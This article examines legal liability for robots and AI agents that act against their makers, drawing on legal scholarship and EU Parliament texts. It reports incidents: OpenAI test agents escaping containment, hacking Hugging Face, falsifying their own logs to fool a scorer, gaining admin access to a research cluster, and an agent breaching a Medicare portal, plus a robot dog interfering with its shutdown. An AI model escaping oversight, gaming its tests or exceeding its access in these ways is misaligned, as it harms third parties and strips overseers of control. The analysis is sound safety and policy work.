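# Legal liability for robots and AI systems that turn against their makers or endanger humanity

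## The argument and the legal ideas behind it

Legal liability for robots and AI systems is the area of law that determines who is responsible when a machine that chooses its own actions does harm. Those who are liable may have to pay compensation (civil liability) or face punishment (criminal liability). Most of the subject concerns ordinary accidents, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, but some lawyers have also considered machines that act against the people who built them or endanger humanity as a whole. They argue that such harm could be too great for a court to remedy afterwards, so the law must also act before it occurs.

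An AI-guided robot is a machine that senses the physical world and acts in it as an AI system directs. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, and it may have no body. The maker is whoever develops or manufactures the robot or agent, and the user is whoever puts it to work. Maker and user can want different things, so a robot or agent that does exactly what its user asks may still be acting against its maker's wishes.

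### From Frankenstein to the European Parliament

Legal discussion of these machines began before they existed. In *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence* (1981), Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a political scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, treated the old story of the creature that turns on its creator as a legal problem. He thought advances in computing had made the fantasy a real possibility. He sorted harmful machine behaviour into four general categories, then searched existing law for rules that might fit a machine offender.

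Lehman-Wilzig's article considered six legal categories for robots: product liability, dangerous animals, slavery, diminished capacity, children and agency. Product liability, the liability of a manufacturer or seller for a defective product, fits as long as everyone regards the robot as a complicated machine, and it can extend to importers, repairers and even the people who certified the robot. The rules on dangerous animals would change little about who pays. Lehman-Wilzig nevertheless called the move from products to animals the most critical step, because the law would then be treating the machine as having something like consciousness, and the "higher" categories would inevitably follow. McNally and Inayatullah quoted the article at length in *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century* in the 1980s, when both worked as planners for the Hawaii courts.

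Lehman-Wilzig (2007), a published lecture, added historical precedents. Ancient Jewish law required closer supervision from the owner of a goring ox than from the owner of a docile sheep. It did not hold masters liable for injuries their slaves caused, on the ground that a slave could understand the consequences. Roman law took the same approach to crimes but held masters liable in civil cases. The lecture also used children and people of diminished capacity as models of a mind that the law recognises but does not hold fully responsible. In discussing agency, where one person acts on another's behalf, it contrasted a butler, whose employer decides how to do the job, with an airline pilot, whose passenger decides only the destination. The 1981 article had called agency "tailor-made" for the humanoid robot because an agent needs no legal capacity of its own, so even a slave or an infant could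 serve.

These models differ a good deal on who pays, but all of them assume that courts still function and can still hold someone liable. The Jewish rule on slaves comes closest to the problem robots would raise. It excused the master, so an injured person could seek compensation only from the slave. McNally and Inayatullah pointed out that a robot in that position has no money or property. They expected manufacturers to argue one day that a robot had reprogrammed itself since leaving the factory and should alone be liable for the damages.

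In *Criminal liability of the artificial intelligence* (2017), Oleksandr Radutniy, who teaches criminal law in Kharkiv, Ukraine, discussed how criminal law might deal with superintelligence, meaning an AI that has improved itself past human ability. Such a system might have its own goals, use people against their will to get resources, and want to be the only intelligence. Radutniy was open to treating AI as a subject of criminal law, with penalties for "electronic entities" modelled on those for companies. But Radutniy also stated the background assumption that reflections on an AI's liability "make sense only if mankind retains control over it".

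Radutniy supports the condition with little more than quotations from a popular book on AI, but there is a simple argument for it. The penalties for companies under Ukrainian law are fines, forfeiture of property and liquidation. A state can impose these only on a body it can overpower, so it could not liquidate a machine that it could not switch off.

Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, raised the same worry in 2016 when she drafted a report asking the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, for rules on liability for robots. In Recital I, one of the lettered opening paragraphs that give the reasons for the request, the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades. If nobody prepared for this, it could challenge "humanity's capacity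 to control its own creation" and perhaps also "to ensure the survival of the species".

Parliament did not keep that wording. In October 2016 one member, Angel Dzhambazki, tabled a milder version, recorded in Parltrack's *Activities of Angel DZHAMBAZKI related to 2015/2103(INL)*. It referred to AI that nobody had "closely monitored" and moved the challenge to "some future point". Parliament softened the wording further in its resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Recital P keeps only the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity", and no longer mentions a few decades, human control or the survival of the species.

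Parliament made the cut without finding that the danger was imaginary. Paragraph 3 of the same resolution calls it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". In January 2017 Delvaux was still warning of an "apocalyptic scenario where robots turn on their human masters", according to AFP's *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017), and Parliament went on to ask for emergency stop controls. But the adopted text no longer gives the survival of humanity as a reason for changing liability law. Its reasons are more modest and concern who pays. Parliament softened the language on this too. The draft had called the ordinary rules "insufficient" for autonomous robots, while the resolution only raises the question of whether they are sufficient, although a later recital still concludes that traditional rules will not be enough once a robot can take autonomous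 decisions.

### What liability is for

In a civil case, the injured person (the claimant) sues a defendant, whom the court can order to pay. The main aim is compensation, which means using money to put the claimant as close as possible to the position they would have been in without the harm. The usual ground is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Some activities and products carry strict liability, which means the defendant must pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. The European Parliament described existing law in similar terms, saying that fault rules apply when the cause of a robot's act can be traced to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it, and that strict liability can also apply.

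The second aim is deterrence. Suppose a maker of warehouse robots knows that each robot has a one in a thousand chance per year of crushing a worker, and that a court would award the family €5 million. The maker's expected liability is €5,000 per robot per year, so a guard that removes the risk is worth fitting if it costs less than that per year. Courts impose liability after harm occurs, but much of its use lies in how people act beforehand because they expect it. A maker who does not expect anyone to collect has no expected liability to weigh against the cost of the guard.

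Under criminal law, by contrast, the state prosecutes, the penalty may be prison or a fine, and most serious crimes require a guilty mind, meaning intention, knowledge or recklessness. A conviction deters and expresses blame, but it may leave the victim without compensation. A victim can also be fully compensated when nobody has committed a crime. In Horizons' *What happens if a chatbot instigates a murder?*, Susanne Beck, a professor of criminal law in Hanover, does not object if nobody is punished for some accidents involving autonomous machines. Society already accepts the dangers of road traffic and nuclear power because it finds them useful. In her view, the injured person can still be compensated through civil liability.

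Beck's point matters for what lawyers call a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine does harm and no human meets the conditions for responsibility. Such a gap in criminal law may not exist in civil law. Even if no one had a guilty mind, a court can order a manufacturer to pay under strict liability, provided a manufacturer exists and has the money.

Regulation, unlike liability, acts before anything has gone wrong. A public authority sets rules for makers and users, and it can penalise a breach that has hurt nobody. The 2017 resolution proposed, for instance, a register of advanced robots and a "black box" in each to record its operations and the logic behind its decisions. A black box would also help a court afterwards, so the line between regulation and liability is not always sharp. Because the authority acts early, it has to guess where the danger lies, and its rules burden the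 makers and users of many machines that would never have harmed anyone.

### The argument in premises

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI-guided robots and AI agents can act in ways their makers neither intended nor foresaw, even against the makers themselves.
2. The harm could exceed anything a defendant can repair, up to harm to humanity.
3. Liability works only if the law can hold someone answerable, if that someone can pay or undergo punishment, and if courts and claimants survive.
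4. At the extreme, these conditions fail.

The conclusion is that the law must also act before the harm.

None of the sources above makes this argument in quite this form. The idea that liability presupposes control comes from Radutniy, and the scale of the danger comes from recital I of the 2016 draft. Concern about finding someone answerable appears throughout both Parliament texts. Nevejans (2016) partly shares that concern in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study that Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee commissioned. She thought most areas of law were coping with autonomous robots, but that civil liability might struggle where damage "cannot be easily traced back to human error".

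The word "also" in the conclusion matters because nothing in the argument suggests abolishing liability for the accidents it handles well. The argument applies to any machine that does something its maker did not want and could not undo, whether or not the machine is conscious or malicious. The conditions can also fail well short of catastrophe. If a small company's product does a billion euros of damage, most claimants will not get their money, even though they are alive and the courts are open.

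A critic of this conclusion could argue that makers are not really taken by surprise, because they know roughly what can go wrong when they release their machines. A critic could also accept the surprises but regard harm to humanity as too remote to shape the law. The requirement that a defendant be able to pay is perhaps the weakest premise, because the money need not come from the defendant. The members of Parliament who backed Delvaux's report wanted compulsory insurance and a fund to ensure full compensation for victims. That would help many victims, but a fund can pay only while there are institutions to run it and people to receive the money.

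The argument also has a logical gap, because the failure of liability in extreme cases does not show that preventive rules would work in them. The conclusion assumes that an authority can recognise a dangerous machine in time and make its maker obey, without sacrificing more than society will accept. Radutniy doubted that any country or corporation would give up AI research while it promised an advantage over competitors. If that is right, preventive rules would be hard to enforce.

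### Who or what suffers the harm

"Harm" covers very different things in this debate, and liability breaks down differently for each.

Liability law normally deals with harm to a person's legally protected interests, such as life, health and property. That person may be a bystander, a user or the maker. Harm to the maker is an awkward case because the maker is the one others would sue. If a company's AI agent wrecks the company's own servers, the company may have no one to sue, except perhaps a supplier, and liability then gives it little extra reason to be careful.

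Liability also depends on the legal order, meaning a society's law and the courts and authorities that apply it. An AI agent could corrupt a country's land registry and court files without injuring anyone in the ordinary sense. The claimants would all be alive and the maker might be rich, but nobody could prove a claim or enforce a judgment. A machine failure that killed ten thousand people would be far worse, but a working court could still divide the maker's assets among the families, even if the assets covered only a fraction of the loss.

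Harm to humanity is different again, and recital I of the 2016 draft combined two forms of it. Humanity might lose the capacity "to be in charge of its own destiny", or it might not survive. Loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, could cause the first and leave everyone alive. People would then have grievances, but no authority could act on them against the machine. After extinction, there would be no one left to bring a claim. Radutniy's list of what AI might threaten, the interests of "man, society and state", does not list humanity separately, although the article closes by referring to the preservation of mankind.

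### Whether science fiction belongs in legal analysis

Some lawyers think much of this should be left alone because it sounds like a film. Andrea Bertolini, who worked on an EU-funded project on robot law, argued in *Robots as Products* (2013) that science fiction should not guide legal analysis, because it predicts technology no better than anything else does. Bertolini also thought that confusing the two does practical harm. Stories of revolt stir up fear that can hold back useful machines. They also encourage lawyers to write rules for "the robot" in general, although a vacuum cleaner and a surgical robot have little in common and need different incentives.

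Bertolini was answering Lehman-Wilzig directly. Lehman-Wilzig had defended the 1981 article's use of fiction by arguing that nobody is able "to distinguish a priori the truly impossible from the merely fantastic", so all possibilities deserve attention and science fiction is useful for outlining the problem.

This seems a sound reason for asking a question, but it is too broad a reason for making law, since it would give legislators equal reason to consider every plot. Radutniy's article, for example, presents an imaginary scenario from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* as fact. It describes the scenario's "Busy Child" as an existing computer, running at 36.8 petaflops, which became ten and then a hundred times as intelligent as a human after its developers had cut it off from the internet. The article's claim that such machines are close depends partly on the Busy Child, but Radutniy's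 condition about control does not.

Bertolini's positive argument is harder to dismiss. He distinguished strong autonomy, which means self-awareness and free will, from weak autonomy, which means operating without constant supervision. He argued that strong autonomy would force a change in the law but weak autonomy would not. The ability to learn would not either, because a robot that learns is still either carrying out a program or using a freedom its producer gave it. He concluded that robots are products and that their producers can be held responsible for them. If he is right, the law can nearly always hold someone responsible. But the producer may be unable to pay, and the argument doesn't cover a harm that also destroys the courts.

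Nevejans shares Bertolini's impatience with fiction but still takes the large danger seriously. She told the committee to resist calls for a legal personality "based on science fiction", and she worried that Western tales such as the Golem would turn the public against the phrase "smart robot". In the same study she endorsed the point in recital I about humanity keeping control of its creations. Parliament removed that point from the recitals a few months later.

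## What it means for a robot to turn against its maker

The argument's first premise is that these machines can do things their makers neither intended nor foresaw. People often say that such a machine "turned on" someone or "went rogue". These phrases cover events with very different causes, and a court needs to know the cause to decide who is liable.

### Malfunction, misuse, overreach and revolt

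Suppose a warehouse robot drives into the control room of the company that built it and wrecks the equipment. There might be four quite different explanations.

The robot may have malfunctioned. Perhaps a sensor failed, or the designers never considered that someone might leave the control-room door open. A malfunctioning robot is not working towards the damage, so it does not adapt to cause it. If someone shuts the door, the robot bumps into it or stops. Engineers can often prove a malfunction by finding the faulty part or design gap and reproducing the accident. Lawyers can then trace the fault to whoever designed, installed or maintained the machine, and existing law handles that kind of case best.

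An outsider may hijack a robot, or its own user may turn it into a weapon. Such a robot can persist and get around obstacles, but it is carrying out a person's aim. The evidence for misuse is therefore mostly about people, such as records of who logged in and what commands they sent. Misuse matters in law because there is then a human with a guilty mind. The maker may also be liable, for example if it left the robot open to commands from anyone.

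In a case of overreach, the machine pursues the goal that its maker or user gave it, but by means that its maker forbade or never considered. Suppose the company told the robot to clear the aisles as fast as possible, and the robot wrecks the equipment in the control room because it enforces a speed limit. This is overreach because the robot would have left the room alone if there were no speed limit. No human wanted the damage, so a guilty mind is hard to find, but a human did choose the goal and decide what the robot could reach. If the maker had forbidden the means, that is some evidence that it foresaw the danger, whereas a maker who never thought of the danger can at least argue that no reasonable person would have.

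In a revolt, the machine works against its maker's control for a goal of its own. For example, a robot might wreck a control room because people could switch it off from there, and it would do so whatever its assigned task. This does not require consciousness or hatred. A goal counts as the machine's own if nobody assigned it and it explains what the machine does across different tasks. The best evidence of such a goal would be that the machine sacrifices its assigned task to it, or keeps pursuing it after someone cancels the task. A revolt is the hardest case to trace to a human decision. Radutniy also made human control a condition for any talk of an AI's liability, and a revolt removes that control.

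Resisting shutdown does not by itself prove that a robot has revolted against its maker. A warehouse robot assigned to clear the aisles might disable its off switch only because it cannot do that job while it is off. That would be overreach rather than revolt, though it could be just as dangerous for the people in the warehouse.

### Two deaths in factories

The best-known early deaths caused by robots count as malfunctions. On 25 January 1979 Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts, and a robot that retrieved parts from the rack struck and killed him. His family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, arguing that the robot lacked proper safety devices. In 1983 a jury awarded the family $10 million.

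Kenji Urada died in July 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. He had gone inside the safety barrier to work on a robot without shutting it down completely, and its arm pushed him into another machine. Kawasaki made industrial robots itself, so the death looks a little like the old story of a creature turning on its creator. The death does not seem to have led to any well-known court judgment.

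Both robots followed fixed programs, without AI guidance, and could not tell a person from a metal part. Each would have made the same movement if the man had been standing a few metres away. The failure lay in the design of the workplace and the machine, and in the Williams case a court readily held a company liable.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of AI acting against its maker's wishes involves software. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out the entire intrusion. It gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys used to access a system. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events.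 Staff found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents these were. Its staff suspected misuse, either of a commercial model with its safeguards broken or of a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. That was a sensible guess, because misuse and overreach can look exactly alike to the victim, and the maker usually holds the records that distinguish them.

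Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The company had been testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. It had also tried to keep them off the open internet. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them cheat. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym.

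In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the trouble to 12 May, when an agent in training could not get a file it needed and left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents began leaving notes too, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and around the same time an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI's repairs also wiped the message board, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

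The agents had a new message board by the next day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and six days on its premises. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and about 95 per cent of those 700 ran on the research model.

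The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found that during this time the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server programs that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. The two companies did not estimate the loss in their July statements.

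After that, the agents went further into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, a group of linked computers. An alert that day set off an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI linked the incident to the one Hugging Face had made public. The company found no effect on customer data. It stopped the tests and later cut off access to the research model, even for its own researchers.

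Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His remark was about the company and does not address what the agents were trying to do. By late August, OpenAI's language about the incident had become graver. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" and acknowledges that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

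### Whether the agents went rogue

The day after OpenAI's announcement, the German broadcaster DW published the news under the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). OpenAI's statement had not used the word "rogue", and some experts thought the word was misleading.

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that its way out was to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but unfair if it meant the model had developed malicious goals. He also disputed that the agents had only followed orders, because hacking another company was clearly not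 an acceptable way to do the task. Stephen Casper of Harvard emphasised the humans' role, saying the test seemed to him neither well contained nor well monitored.

Later evidence supports Casper, and a negligence claim would start from it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described early signals that OpenAI had missed, and OpenAI concedes that some of them should have triggered an earlier response. The company already had a system that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

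But a failure of containment explains only how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, not why they did. A zookeeper who leaves a gate open is to blame for a tiger's escape even if nobody led it out, so Casper and Hobbhahn can both be right. Woodward's version is harder to accept. According to Wijk and colleagues, each agent was instructed to use only one specific flaw in its target software and warned that any other approach would fail. By attacking a different company, the agents went against those instructions.

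The incident strongly supports the half of the premise about intent. OpenAI plainly did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, let alone take over its own research cluster. It is much less clear whether OpenAI could have foreseen this. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May and had linked a security alert to ExploitGym in June. They may not have expected an attack on another company, but by 7 July they knew that these agents did not stay within the environments OpenAI put them in.

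### Telling overreach from revolt

The agents knew they were going beyond their task. The models write out their reasoning as they work, and Wijk and colleagues found agents repeatedly noting that the attack was out of scope. One observed that its user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another carried on anyway, explaining "task impossible, peers doing it". Early reports had made the agents sound innocent. Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI did not know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who thought, perhaps correctly, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

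An agent can knowingly break a rule while still trying to do its task, and most of the evidence suggests that these agents did so. Wijk and colleagues used AI to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and classified 97 of them as wanting to find out how ExploitGym would score their work. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. The tasks suggest the same motive, because the agents that made trouble were mostly stuck on theirs. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board were from this group.

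The agents were also mistaken about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the tasks. They believed, based on a published paper on ExploitGym, that the scorer would check how they had got the data and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers and passed, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. A false belief about the test explains their behaviour better than a wish to escape human control.

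Some of the agents' behavior fits this account less well. Agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could only benefit others, and about two thirds of the 100 showed a broader interest in collecting credentials or shared infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm" or "collective". No human had assigned them that goal. But many of the agents that sacrificed themselves thought they had already spoiled their own chances, and the group's goal was still to find a way to pass the test.

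A critic could go further and argue that OpenAI had asked the agents to demonstrate a particular skill, not to pass the test. On this view, the agents wanted a high score without the skill, and that desire was already an end of their own. OpenAI's account of the training makes this plausible. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden piece of software found a way to copy it instead, and the training process rewarded it for doing so. This kind of cheating became more common as training went on.

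If that counts as a revolt, though, so does a student cheating in an exam, and the word no longer singles out machines that resist control. For the law, it probably matters more that the agents got their interest in scores from OpenAI's training, even if by accident. A court can then examine a human decision, which might not be possible in a true revolt.

Experiments could do more than arguments about words to show whether the agents were overreaching or in revolt. If they were overreaching, they should stop trying to break into things once someone gives them tasks they can solve or tells them that the score no longer counts. Agents in revolt would continue and would have reason to hide it. In one relevant test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software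 that ChatGPT uses. The behavior of agents with a fixed purpose of their own should not change so much with their instructions, unless they were also pretending to behave well.

The evidence on whether agents hide their actions is mixed. Wijk and colleagues found that agents put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some false entries. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. There was little sign that they wanted to deceive people, and the clearest examples of such deception were misleading labels on malicious files. One agent stopped another from emailing a researcher to ask for data because it considered this manipulation. Yet only a handful of agents in the transcripts considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none did.

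Overreach is the best reading of the incident on this evidence, but the evidence has two large gaps. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, so they could not try the most informative experiments. Their remit also ended on 13 July, so it did not cover the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster six days later, when the agents were acting most directly against their maker.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

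A smaller incident in Australia is easier to classify. According to documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, probably a slip for 18 June, the date in the United States at the time. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) also places it in June.

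The damage was slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the files "not particularly sensitive". He compared the agent to someone who climbs a low fence unasked. This is a nearly pure case of overreach, since the agent took data for its assigned research after the owner refused.

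The delay angered the government. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but did not tell Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach for another nine days. ABC News reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. An injured party cannot sue over an intrusion it does not know about, and only the maker knew about this one.

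Lying to humans is not a reliable sign of revolt. If the agent in this case had instead written to the portal's staff, posing as a researcher with permission to see the files, it would still have been overreach, because the lie would have served the assigned research.

In such a hypothetical case, the maker could learn more by rerunning the scenario under different conditions. If the maker made clear that the staff were real people and not part of a test, and the agent still told the same lie, ignorance would not explain the lie. If the agent kept lying when it no longer needed the files for its task, a revolt would be harder to rule out.

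### Machines with bodies

There is much less to report about AI-guided robots, whose known accidents are overwhelmingly malfunctions. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her several seconds earlier, but its software kept reclassifying her, and the safety driver was not watching the road. The car failed to recognise a pedestrian away from a crossing. This was a terrible fault but an ordinary kind, and did not involve the car pursuing its destination at her expense.

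The closest thing to evidence of a robot revolting comes from a laboratory. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had a language model control a robot dog and found that it sometimes interfered with the dog's shutdown mechanism. The robot was on patrol at the time, and shutting it down would have ended the patrol. As with the warehouse robot and its off switch, the behaviour is ambiguous, but overreach is the simpler explanation. No well-documented accident outside a laboratory involves a robot working against its maker for a goal of its own.

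This is weak evidence that robots are safer than software agents. Most robots perform narrow tasks and have little opportunity to form elaborate plans, whereas OpenAI was running tens of thousands of capable agents at once. Engineers are now putting language models into robots, and tendencies a model learned in training may remain when it controls a body. Robots are somewhat easier to guard against, because people can see them coming and there are fewer copies of them.

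It may also be harder to establish why a robot did something. Wijk and colleagues could sort the agents' motives only because the agents had written out their reasoning and OpenAI had kept it. If a robot arm injures an engineer who was about to switch it off, the movement alone will not show whether the arm malfunctioned or was removing an obstacle to its task. The "black box" that the European Parliament wanted in advanced robots would help only if it recorded the robot's reasoning as well as its movements.

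## How harm could spread from one victim to humanity

The accidents described so far harmed few people. Robert Williams and Elaine Herzberg were each the only victim, and the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. The argument's second premise is that such machines could do more harm than any defendant can repair, up to harm to humanity. This can be true only if a fault in one machine can lead to disaster for a great many people.

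### One fault in a whole fleet

Unlike human drivers, robots of the same model run the same software, so a mistake in one is usually a mistake in all of them. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about six metres along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. The software had misclassified the collision and was pulling the car over. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars because any of them might have done the same.

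Updates add to the danger because a maker can change every machine within hours. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand.

Suppose a maker has a million household robots (the numbers here are invented). A worn joint might injure one person per 10,000 robots each year. A shared software fault might have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of making every robot injure someone on the same day. Both faults average 100 injuries a year, but in any given year the software fault would cause either no injuries or a million in one day.

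| | Worn joint | Shared software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average injuries per year | 100 | 100 |
| Injuries in a typical year | 80 to 120 | 0 |
| Injuries on the worst day | 2 or 3 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that testing 10,000 robots for a year reveals the fault | 63% | 0.01% |

The standard deviation measures how far a year's total typically differs from the average. For N robots that each have a yearly chance p of injuring someone, it is √(Np(1−p)), or about 10 here, if they fail independently. If they all fail together, it is N√(p(1−p)), or about 10,000.

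The worn joint injures about two people a week, so the maker can find the cause and replace the part long before the hundredth injury. With the shared fault, the maker gets no such warning. Testing more robots doesn't help either, because they all pass or fail together. A million injuries in one day are also worse than a million spread over years. For example, in a city with 20,000 of these robots and room for 500 emergency patients a day, most of the injured would wait too long for treatment.

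Real fleets fall between these extremes. Many robots would be charging or in an empty room, and a careful maker sends an update to a few machines first. That catches faults that appear immediately, but not those that appear only in unusual conditions. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road. At some dark junctions, the cars' software requested confirmation from remote staff, and the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them.

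A fault could also spread from one maker to another, because rival robots may depend on the same AI model. The three largest suppliers reportedly have over 60 per cent of the market for AI models that other companies reach over the internet, according to the July 2026 preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts. An attacker could also exploit this shared dependence. The report cites research in which instructions hidden in documents or code caused widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

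### Weapons, vehicles and infrastructure

A single machine can also harm many people if it controls something they all need. In August 2003, a software bug disabled the alarms in an Ohio power company's control room, so the operators did not realise that their lines were failing, and a blackout spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. No AI was involved, but an AI agent running the same equipment could cause a blackout by overreaching as well as by malfunctioning, for instance if it cut off a district to meet a power-saving target.

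Someone or something could take control of many vehicles or robots at once. In 2015 two security researchers took control of a moving Jeep through its internet connection, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In September 2025 other researchers disclosed a flaw in robot dogs and humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker could use one infected robot to infect others within Bluetooth range.

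An error involving nuclear weapons could come closest to harming humanity as a whole. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. If a state let software respond before an officer could assess the alarm, a similar error might lead to a nuclear launch.

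In all these cases people could still step in. Engineers restored most of the power within two days, Chrysler fixed the cars, and Petrov had time to question the warning on his screen. Even enormous harm can be temporary, as long as someone can switch off the faulty equipment and start again.

### Loss of control

Loss of control would take that ability away. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed its preliminary report with a brief on the Hugging Face incident. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio listed three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

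OpenAI could stop its agents because they depended on its computers. To threaten humanity, agents would have to copy themselves to machines their maker could not reach, and obtain money or human helpers to keep those machines running. They would then need to control something people cannot do without, or do damage faster than people could respond. Each step gives people another chance to notice and intervene, and no known AI system has completed them all.

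The panel worries that people may not notice the danger. Its preliminary report warns that leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested and can produce misleading results. It also finds no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions and no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. When the panel announced the report, Bengio said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

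The lack of a guarantee is weak evidence on its own, since science cannot guarantee the safety of much else that people do. The later brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, according to the page that introduces it, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel also declined to treat this uncertainty as a sign that people will keep control. It found that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, even though the failures can cross borders.

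### How high the risk is now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for it. They also found that safety testing before release had become harder because more models could tell a test from real use.

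That judgement is already old for this field. According to the report, agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems could finish doubled every four to seven months. The summer's incidents also happened after the report.

In the most detailed recent assessment, its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its own models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both hidden and present in all situations. If they did, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

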